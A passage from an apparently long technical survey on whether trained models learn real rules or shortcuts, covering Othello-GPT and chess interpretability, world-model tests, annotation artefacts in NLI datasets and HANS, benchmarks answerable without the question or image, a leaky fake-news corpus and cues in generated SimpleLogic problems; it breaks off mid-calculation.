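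Much of this regularity probably comes from the notation. In these 20 tokens, every odd position holds a starting square and every even one a destination, and the player changes after every two tokens. A head could therefore produce any of the four patterns from position alone. Othello-GPT fits this explanation, since its moves take one token each and its stripes are one token wide, while the blocks in the big checkers pattern are two tokens wide. Davis and Sukthankar also link the patterns to the regular structure of the notation. One could test this by giving the model random squares in the same format. If the patterns remain, they don't depend on the game.

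The patterns could still be useful, because the model has to keep track of whose turn it is and whether to name a starting square or a destination next. But how a bishop moves, or whether a king is in check, depends on specific squares, and none of the four patterns concerns those.

Averaging over games can also hide a head that responds to specific squares, just as averaging over heads can make sharply focused heads look diffuse. If the head concentrates on a different token in each game, its average map looks evenly spread. Davis and Sukthankar found three heads with diffuse average maps in the last layer and suggest that these heads depend heavily on the position. They may be right, but the average maps would also look diffuse if the heads spread their attention evenly in every game. Measuring how much each attention weight varies between games could distinguish the two cases. Averaging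 thus favours patterns that follow the notation, because all the games share it. Openings also resemble one another, so attention in the first ten moves is weak evidence about attention later in the game.

Of the 37 heads in the table, 32 are in the first seven layers. Davis and Sukthankar also converted the vectors after each layer into a provisional prediction, which was already close to the final one by the ninth layer. They infer from this that the regular heads interact with the choice of moves. They did not disable any heads, so their only evidence is that most of the regular heads and most of the change in the predictions occur in the earlier layers.

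### Many local rules

If Othello-GPT's attention maps are nearly the same in every game, the model must do most of the work of flipping discs elsewhere. In 2024, a group of researchers examined the neurons in its feed-forward networks, which are units that each respond to a combination of inputs. Their best guess was that the model updates the board by combining many independent rules, each covering only a few squares, rather than by following a single compact procedure.

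For example, when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This rule is often right, because a disc on A4 can trap discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But it doesn't depend on the discs' colours, so it sometimes applies when nothing should flip. The model then usually gets these squares right only in later layers, after other rules have outweighed the mistake.

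The group also studied how the model computes legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that make some move legal. For 75% of them, they found a neuron in the later layers that detected the arrangement, or a small set of arrangements allowing the same move, with an F1 above 0.99. Disabling such a neuron lowered the move's probability by only 1.5% on average, but hardly affected other moves. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are almost never legal early in a game. The group could not rule out that the model also contains a more compact algorithm.

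Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree used a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the same neurons with their average activity made its predictions much worse.

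Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the specific functions that the trees describe. For each square, they chose two arrangements that would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They disabled the neurons for the first arrangement and compared positions where only that one applied with positions where only the other did. The move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of the first kind of position and 9.4% of the second. When they excluded the 12 squares around the centre, where the method had worked poorly, the figures were 34.4% and 7.9%. So the neurons matter more for their own arrangement than for another one. But in roughly two thirds or more of the first kind of position, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, and they conclude that the model has other mechanisms they missed.

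The student project that studied the attention heads offers mild evidence against the account. The student looked for neurons that follow rules of the form "these discs, in this direction, must flip", then disabled all neurons in a layer except those whose rules applied to the current move. If the rules were sufficient, the right discs should still have flipped. In most layers, the result was no better than disabling every neuron, and it was better only in later layers, where many neurons remained active. The student tested just one kind of rule and warned of a possible error in the code. The experiment was also a stricter test than the ablations by Singh and colleagues, because a small set of neurons had to flip the right discs without any others to correct errors.

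### Whether a general algorithm would fit

People who discussed the 2024 findings doubted that a transformer of this size could do the task in a more general way. The obvious algorithm updates the board after every move, which can take 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers. At move 20, the fifth layer can use what the first four layers computed at move 19, but not the finished board from move 19 if that board emerges only in layer 6. A component that calculates flips would need its own earlier results as input, but these aren't available in time. The model therefore has to work with boards that are only probably right, and many overlapping rules that correct one another may be close to the best it can do.

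Another reply questions the contrast between rules and algorithms. An ordinary program for checking Othello moves has a few loops, but running it takes a long series of small checks, one for each square and direction. If those checks all happened at once, they might look like a mass of unrelated rules. On this view, it matters whether the model's rules have a short common description, such as one pattern repeated across the board. This criterion is useful, but it makes the claim that the model has an algorithm harder to refute. It would help to know whether the neurons for different parts of the board follow the same rules and make the same mistakes.

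### Testing for a consistent map

Researchers can also test a model without examining its internals, by checking whether its predictions are consistent with a single board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that counting legal moves is a poor way to check this. For example, players could drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

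Vafa and colleagues therefore compare pairs of move lists. If two lists lead to the same position, the same continuations must be legal after both. The compression test generates 30 continuations from the model after one list and checks whether the model gives every move in them a probability above 1% after the other. The model fails if any move falls short. If two lists lead to different positions, some continuation must be legal after one and not the other. The distinction test compares these real differences with the model's. Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

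They applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to three new models trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route consists of a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". One model was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances, and one on random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and probes could read the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

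The researchers also introduced detours, replacing some of the model's choices with random legal ones. The last two columns show how many complete games or routes were valid without detours and when each choice had a 10% chance of replacement:

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
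| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Taxi, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The detour results are the most convincing. The compression and recall scores are partly unfair to models trained on purposeful moves, because such a model may give a legal but foolish move a probability below 1%, and the test then scores the move as if the model had classed it as illegal. The detour test has no such threshold and checks only whether the moves the model chooses are legal. It also puts the model in situations missing from its training data. Shortest-path data includes no drivers heading the wrong way, so a model could do well in training by learning either the street map or only which turns usually follow on a sensible route.

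The compression test is also very strict. If each of the 30 continuations had 50 turns, one disagreement in about 2,000 turns would lower the score to 0.50. The random-walk model's score therefore doesn't mean that half of its map is wrong. But other evidence suggests that its map is not quite consistent. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map from the routes the model generated, adding a false street only when a route required one. Some streets on this map ran in impossible directions, and others would have to pass over the surrounding blocks. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone don't explain the model's errors.

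### Random or purposeful data

The random datasets were also much larger than the purposeful ones, so these comparisons don't by themselves show that models learn rules from random data and shortcuts from purposeful data. The random Othello games outnumbered the tournament games used in training by almost 180 to 1, and the random walks contained about 39 times as many tokens as the shortest paths. Quantity alone can't explain the taxi results, though, because the routes with altered distances had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest paths, and the model trained on them was no better.

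Balogh and Jelasity had chess models play Black against an opponent that made only legal moves, and recorded how often each model eventually made an illegal one. When the opponent chose its moves at random, a model trained on 10 million random games failed in 67.3% of games, while one trained on 16 million human games failed in 10.7%. With 500,000 training games of each kind, the failure rates were 95.4% for random games and 82.3% for high-quality games. When the opponent instead played the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability, the order reversed, with failure rates of 41.9% for random games and 51.3% for high-quality ones.

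Models trained on human games may do better partly because their test games are shorter, since a model that imitates good players might checkmate a random opponent before making a mistake. Still, random data are clearly not always better. When the opponent looked for moves that would provoke an error, the model trained on 10 million random games failed 97.2% of the time, and all 24 models made errors.

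### What carries over to new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model uses the board when it learns something new. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each Othello position, trained the model further on a few examples, and checked its answers on new move lists. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists that lead to the same position, and its answers for different positions should vary independently.

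On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843. By this measure, learning to predict moves did not make the model more likely to use the board. Further tests suggested that models group together positions with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained Mamba, another type of model, to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

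This doesn't contradict the earlier probes and edits, which showed that the board is represented in the model and affects its moves. The new test measures what the model relies on when it has only a few examples of a different task. The standards also differ. A probe that classifies about 99.5% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

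In a similar experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which it did poorly. A program that searched for a formula to describe these force predictions found a different one for each sample of solar systems. One formula left out distance and made the force depend only on a mass, through the cosine of a cosine. Given the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

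In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the set-up was partly to blame. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training, neighbouring points were no more related in the model than distant ones. Even after training, its vectors for these tokens reflected the true coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used plain numbers, and they added noise to the training inputs so that the model would learn to cope with its own small errors.

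They also varied how many past positions the model could attend to. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a(\vec r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\vec a$ its acceleration, which depends only on where it is. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next. With a limit of two, linear probes could read the force from the model almost perfectly (an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100 positions, they read the force less well, at about 0.9, but recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit at 0.998. That model seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. It also predicted more accurately than the model limited to two positions.

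So the same kind of network can learn either account of the orbits, depending on how much of the past it can attend to. The 0.999 is weaker evidence for the Newtonian account than it looks, though. By the formula above, the acceleration can be found by subtraction from the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, so a probe might find the force even if the model never used it to make that prediction. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that has learned the force law would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Training their model on a new task, as Vafa and colleagues did with theirs, would test this directly.

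## Sentence pairs and news articles: labels predictable from the wording alone

A program can compute the correct board after any list of Othello moves, but for most tasks in ordinary language, people have to write the examples or choose the labels. How they do this can leave cues in the data. Such cues let simple classifiers predict labels in two large collections of sentence pairs and a popular collection of fake news, without the evidence the labels were supposed to depend on.

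### How workers wrote the pairs

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. SNLI, which was also used in the 2019 dispute over attention, has about 570,000 such pairs. MultiNLI is a later collection with more varied texts, such as fiction and telephone conversations.

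For both, crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks, read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. The SNLI guidelines gave an example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

| Label | Example in the guidelines | Quick way to write such a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Use more general words or drop details |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Add a reason or detail that the premise leaves out |
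| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Negate the premise, or have everyone do something incompatible with it |

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found traces of annotators' habits throughout the data. "Animal", "outdoors" and "at least" pointed to entailment, "because" and "tall" to neutral, and "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" to contradiction. Saying that someone is asleep contradicts almost any description of what they are doing. "Cat" also pointed to contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs described in the premises showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts, and suspect that the example in the guidelines prompted some of them.

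No single hypothesis has to be wrong for this to happen. The problem lies in the proportions. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, calculated for each word $w$ and label $l$

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

which would be about 1/3 for every label if the word gave nothing away. In the SNLI sentences they counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "instrument" 20 times, 90% of them in entailed sentences.

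The length of a hypothesis also helped predict its label. Neutral hypotheses had a median of nine words, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers evidently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Because the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis that uses only words from its premise is entailed roughly 96% of the time.

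### Reading only the second sentence

Both groups then trained classifiers that never saw the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple one based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and Poliak and colleagues used a recurrent network. Such an experiment is called a partial-input test. Always choosing the most common label gives the chance level:

| | Chance level | Gururangan and colleagues, hypothesis only | Poliak and colleagues, hypothesis only | Best full model at the time |
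|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 83.2% |

Entailment and contradiction are relations between two sentences, so scores this far above a third from one sentence alone mean that the labels are partly predictable for reasons unrelated to inference. An accuracy of 89% on SNLI is therefore weaker evidence of inference than it seems.

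Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on eight other datasets and beat chance on four, for different reasons. In one dataset, the non-entailed sentences often contained grammatical mistakes. In another, many hypotheses said that something was "sentient", and the classifier learned that this is usually true of experts and false of campaigns. This is real knowledge about the world, but the task was supposed to depend on the premise.

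Gururangan and colleagues tested how much the cues helped full models by splitting each test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the artefacts. The gap suggests some reliance, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. A model that followed the classifier's rule would have scored zero on the hard pairs, so the best model was also using other information.

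Deleting the easy pairs doesn't solve the problem. If all contradictions containing "no" are removed, the remaining pairs with "no" are neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels.

### A cue in the data and a cue in use

A high partial-input score means that a model could do well on the dataset without comparing the two sentences, so a good result there no longer shows that a model compares them. The score doesn't show whether a particular model skips the comparison. A model given only the hypothesis has to rely on whatever cues that sentence contains, but a model given both sentences may still use both.

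In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, ignores the premise. They chose SNLI pairs that a simple classifier had labelled correctly, most likely because of cues, and rewrote each premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara. A model that reads only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and score zero.

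RoBERTa averaged about 73% accuracy on 300 rewritten pairs. It did best when a contradiction became an entailment (90%) and worst when a neutral pair became an entailment (42%), so the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70% is slightly overstated. Still, the model clearly used the premise in most cases. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied similar tests to more tasks and datasets and found that some full models rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and data.

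The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low partial-input score that a dataset has no shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) points out that some trivial patterns are visible only in the full input. Word overlap is one example, since detecting it requires comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a shifted test for overlap called HANS. It targets three rules a model might follow instead of working out what the sentences mean. All three predict entailment, and each is a special case of the one before:

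| Rule: the premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis, wrongly predicted to follow |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

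Models may learn these rules because they usually give the right label on the training data. Among MultiNLI's training pairs, 2,158 support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation only in the premise, so a model could learn these as exceptions and keep the rule.

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples from each. Each rule gives the right label for pairs from five templates and the wrong label for pairs from five others. They chose nouns and verbs so that every sentence is plausible, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. They also used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MultiNLI.

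BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, its accuracy was:

| Rule | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The two columns show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time rather than guessing, although the six figures average about 55%, close to what guessing would give. Crowd workers also found HANS fairly hard, with 76% accuracy, but their mistakes were split about equally between the two kinds of pair. BERT sometimes broke the rules. It correctly rejected 39% of the wrong inferences when the premise contained a phrase like "the actor and the doctor", but none when the hypothesis simply swapped subject and object.

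McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's errors on HANS mostly to the training data, because other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% for all three rules and both kinds of pair.

BERT might just have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates withheld from training. On pairs such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" and "The senator saw the actor", accuracy rose from 1% to 93% although BERT had never trained on that template. But when they withheld the passive premises that do entail their hypothesis, accuracy on these fell from 100% to zero. The training data still contained passive premises that don't entail their hypothesis, and BERT had apparently learned that a passive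 premise means "no entailment". On an outside collection of comparisons between animals or people, the extra data raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Where this leaves current models

It is still easy to reproduce the weakness of small models trained on MultiNLI. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the basic version of BERT reaches 84.6% accuracy on MultiNLI but 9.5% on HANS pairs where the lexical overlap rule is wrong. A method that discovers cues and trains the model to discount them raised accuracy on those pairs to 54%, though results varied widely between runs. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that models trained in the ordinary way predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS, which limits their accuracy to about 55%.

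These figures don't describe current language models, which learn from far more varied text and can do the task from instructions, without training on MultiNLI. They may not behave as BERT did. Word overlap may still matter somewhat. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do better at inference when the two sentences shared more wording. This is only a correlation, and paraphrasing can also make a sentence harder to understand.

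The partial-input test has since become more important, because benchmarks for current models have the same weakness. Many are multiple-choice, and people or other models invented the wrong options.

### Answering without the question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

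They then read the models' written reasoning to see how this was possible. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question and answered that. When a model chose the right option on ARC after guessing a question, the guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues therefore object to treating every success on partial input as a flaw. Written reasoning may not report what the answer depended on, although the reasoning they studied passed several checks. They also could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Editing an option gave firmer evidence for one question, which asked what could demonstrate a heat-releasing reaction. Without seeing the question, a model had picked "car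 engine" because the other three options were kitchen items. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model no longer chose the right option.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. When the model saw only the options, it chose the right one 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov then showed it each question's options in eight random orders. It chose correctly all eight times for 1,419 questions, whereas random guessing would be expected to do so for 0.2. The wrong options often don't read like law. For example, the civil code lets children under 14 carry out "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaced "minor" with "various". A model needs legal knowledge to spot this change, but it doesn't need to be able to apply that knowledge to a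 question.

Removing the items that one model can answer without seeing the question does little to stop a stronger model from answering the rest that way. Ovcharov removed every item that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128. Haiku's score on these fell to 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of them correctly without seeing the question.

Some models score above chance in such tests because they favor one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it chose option A for 92% of the questions, and A is correct slightly more often than the other options. Ovcharov corrected for this by placing the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that always chooses A then averages 25%, and a model can average more only if its choices depend on the content of the options. After the correction, GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above chance,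 while 14 of the 18 models tested were within about 3 points of it.

The same test found no leak on another legal benchmark. That benchmark's options have the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question, so they mean nothing without it.

### Answering without the image

Benchmarks that ask questions about pictures have a similar problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks with the images left out, and the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. They often described the missing picture in detail. The 70 to 80% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model with 75% accuracy would keep two thirds of it by guessing at random.

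Their other main experiment doesn't have this weakness. They trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading models, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the hypothesis-only classifiers, this result shows that a model can score well on the benchmark without the intended skill. It doesn't show that the leading models or the radiologists ignored the images.

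Asadi and colleagues also tried cleaning three benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions. Much of that could be luck, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. On the cleaned version of a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% with the images restored, less than the 20% expected from guessing. One explanation is that it often gave the same answer with the image as without it, and the cleaning had kept only questions where that answer was wrong. On a benchmark of university subjects, it fell only from 76.0% to 67.1%, so it must have used the images for many of the remaining questions.

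*Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer based on the text looks the same as one based on the image. Researchers therefore can't tell from a single answer which one the model used, and have to compare its answers with and without the image. They can also write questions that need the image. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six models scored between 1% and 9% without the images.

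### A fake-news corpus with 99% accuracy

Sometimes the cues come from where the examples were collected rather than from how people wrote them. A widely used fake-news corpus combines 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers regularly reach 99% accuracy on it, which is suspicious because people usually can't tell whether a report is true from its text alone.

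Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, looked for three kinds of leak. The first was a field that gives each article's subject. Real articles have only the values "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and fake ones have six others, so a classifier given this field but no text was right every time. The second was the word "Reuters" in brackets, which appeared in 99.21% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. The third was duplication, with 19.37% of the test articles appearing word for word in the training data.

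Verma then used logistic regression, which gives each word or pair of words a weight and adds up the weights. With the subject field removed but the other two leaks left in, its F1 was 0.9935. Removing duplicates and every mention of Reuters lowered this only to 0.9814, so the obvious leaks, though real, were not the main reason the task is so easy.

Several probes suggest that the rest is house style. The words that counted most towards "real" included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in agency reports, while "video", "featured image" and "getty" counted towards "fake". The cues are spread over so many words that deleting the 1,000 most influential ones still left an F1 of 0.926. Training on only 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933. Because all the real articles come from Reuters and all the fake ones come from elsewhere, testing on a random split of this corpus cannot show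 whether a classifier detects falsehood or only recognizes Reuters articles.

Verma therefore tried two other splits on the cleaned data. One tested on later articles than those in training. The other trained on one set of subjects and tested on different ones, for example with real political news in training and real world news in the test. The comparison included the best of four simple word-based classifiers and DistilBERT, the smaller version of BERT. Adjusted scores correct for the lower share of fake articles in the second and third tests:

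| Test | Word-based, F1 | Word-based, adjusted | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Later articles | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Other subjects | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.259 | 0.689 |

The adjustment matters because F1 falls when fakes are rarer, even if a classifier's error rates on real and fake articles stay the same. The word-based classifier still got worse on other subjects. Verma's figures imply that it called 0.6% of real articles fake on the random split and about 5.5% on the new subjects, compared with about 77% on the new subjects for DistilBERT. DistilBERT's adjusted F1 of 0.689 is not much better than the 0.63 from calling everything fake. It may have learned to recognise Reuters's political reporting and to treat anything else as fake. It could still rank the articles fairly well, so a different threshold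 would have helped, but choosing one requires labelled articles on the new subjects.

The usual procedure would not have revealed the collapse to the model's developers. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles with the training subjects, and the collapse occurred with all five random seeds. Testing on later articles did not reveal it either, presumably because the publishers' styles hardly changed over the period.

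Finally, Verma tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of 1,267 political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Depending on the classifier, a random false statement got a higher "fake" score than a random true one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the classifiers were less accurate than calling every statement true. However, LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the change in length and format may explain some of this failure. Verma proposes repeating the test with full articles from another collection and building new datasets in which true and false articles come from the same publisher.

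## Generated logic and path-finding problems: shortcuts in synthetic data

Generated data can contain shortcuts even though a program can calculate every label and avoid the phrasing habits of crowd workers like those who wrote SNLI. Logic problems contain statistical cues to their answers even when every label is correct, and in a simple path-finding task, the training procedure itself gives the network a shortcut.

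### SimpleLogic

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces a class of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists some facts about a person called Alice and some if-then rules, and the task is to decide whether a further statement about her follows. Each problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives, whose meanings don't affect the answer. Each rule has one to three conditions, and there are at most four times as many rules as adjectives. No problem takes more than six steps of reasoning.

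One of their problems has ten adjectives, 36 rules and a single fact, that Alice is frail. The question is whether she is disgusted. To solve it, one keeps adding whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears, a procedure called forward chaining:

| Step | Rules that apply | New conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If frail, then helpless. If frail, then broad-minded. | helpless, broad-minded |
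| 2 | If helpless, then impatient. | impatient |
| 3 | If impatient, then long. | long |
| 4 | No rule adds anything. | none |

The five remaining adjectives are "blushing", "disgusted", "fancy", "frantic" and "gifted". Every rule that leads to one of them has another of the five among its conditions. For example, Alice is disgusted if she is frail, long and fancy, but nothing makes her fancy. The answer is therefore "false".

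Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can represent this procedure by choosing its weights by hand. The first layer turns the text into a list of rules, and each later layer carries out one step of reasoning. Every condition of a rule attends to the places where the same adjective appears as a fact or conclusion. It receives a value between 0.8 and 1 if the adjective is already proved, and between 0 and 0.2 if not. The feed-forward network adds up the values of a rule's three conditions to get a sum $s$, and computes

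$$10\,[\max(0,\,s-2.3)-\max(0,\,s-2.4)]$$

If all three of a rule's conditions are proved, their sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the conclusion counts as proved. If one condition isn't proved, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true. With 12 layers, this network solves every SimpleLogic problem of up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT fails on these problems, a lack of capacity can't be the reason.

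### The same problems, sampled in two ways

Drawing problems with equal probability would be useless, because more than 99.99% of them would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. The rules-first method picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the problem at random, and then calculates the answer. The labels-first method decides which adjectives are true and then draws rules that agree with that decision. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each and trained one BERT on each set. These are the accuracies on new problems, by the number of reasoning steps:

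| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The laws of logic are the same in both samples, so a network that followed them would do equally well on both. A network trained on a mixture of the two samples was highly accurate on that mixture. But its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the labels-first method so that problems had more alternative proofs. As with random Life boards, a method that can produce every case may still produce some kinds too rarely to affect what the network learns.

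Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The results rule out its having learned the exact rule, but the conclusion seems too sweeping for the network trained on rules-first problems. That network solved 99.3% of the two-step problems in the other sample, which it could hardly have done by counting rules or facts. It may have learned something close to forward chaining for short proofs and relied on cues for longer ones. The evidence against the other network looks stronger, because its accuracy on rules-first problems rose between two and six steps, whereas the accuracy of a network that reasoned step by step with occasional errors should have fallen.

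### How a count comes to predict the answer

Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but cannot undo a proof, so problems with more rules should have the answer "true" more often.

Suppose a problem has ten adjectives, three of them facts, and asks about one of the other seven. Each rule has one condition and one conclusion, drawn at random from the ten. A rule proves the queried adjective directly if its condition is one of the three facts (probability 3/10) and its conclusion is the right one of the nine remaining adjectives (1/9). That happens with probability 1/30, so the probability that at least one of $r$ rules does it is

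$$1-\left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{r}$$

A direct proof exists for 29% of problems with 10 rules and 74% of problems with 40. If only direct proofs count, and half of the problems have 10 rules and half have 40, a network that answers "true" for 40 rules and "false" for 10 is right 73% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "true".

In the real rules-first sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The number of facts is a similar cue, and so is the average length of the rules, since a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Unlike the cues that people left in SNLI, those in SimpleLogic follow from logic itself, so they will appear in almost any sample that isn't designed to avoid them. But their strength depends on the sampling method, so a network that relies on them will make mistakes when the method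 changes.

### Removing the cues

One can remove the rule-count cue by discarding problems until half of those with each number of rules are true. Done naively, this would keep 6,822 of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules but only 339 of the 2,322 with 80. To keep the dataset's size and its mix of rule counts, one has to generate more problems to begin with. If a share $p$ of the problems with some property have the more common answer, the necessary factor is at least

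$$k=\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

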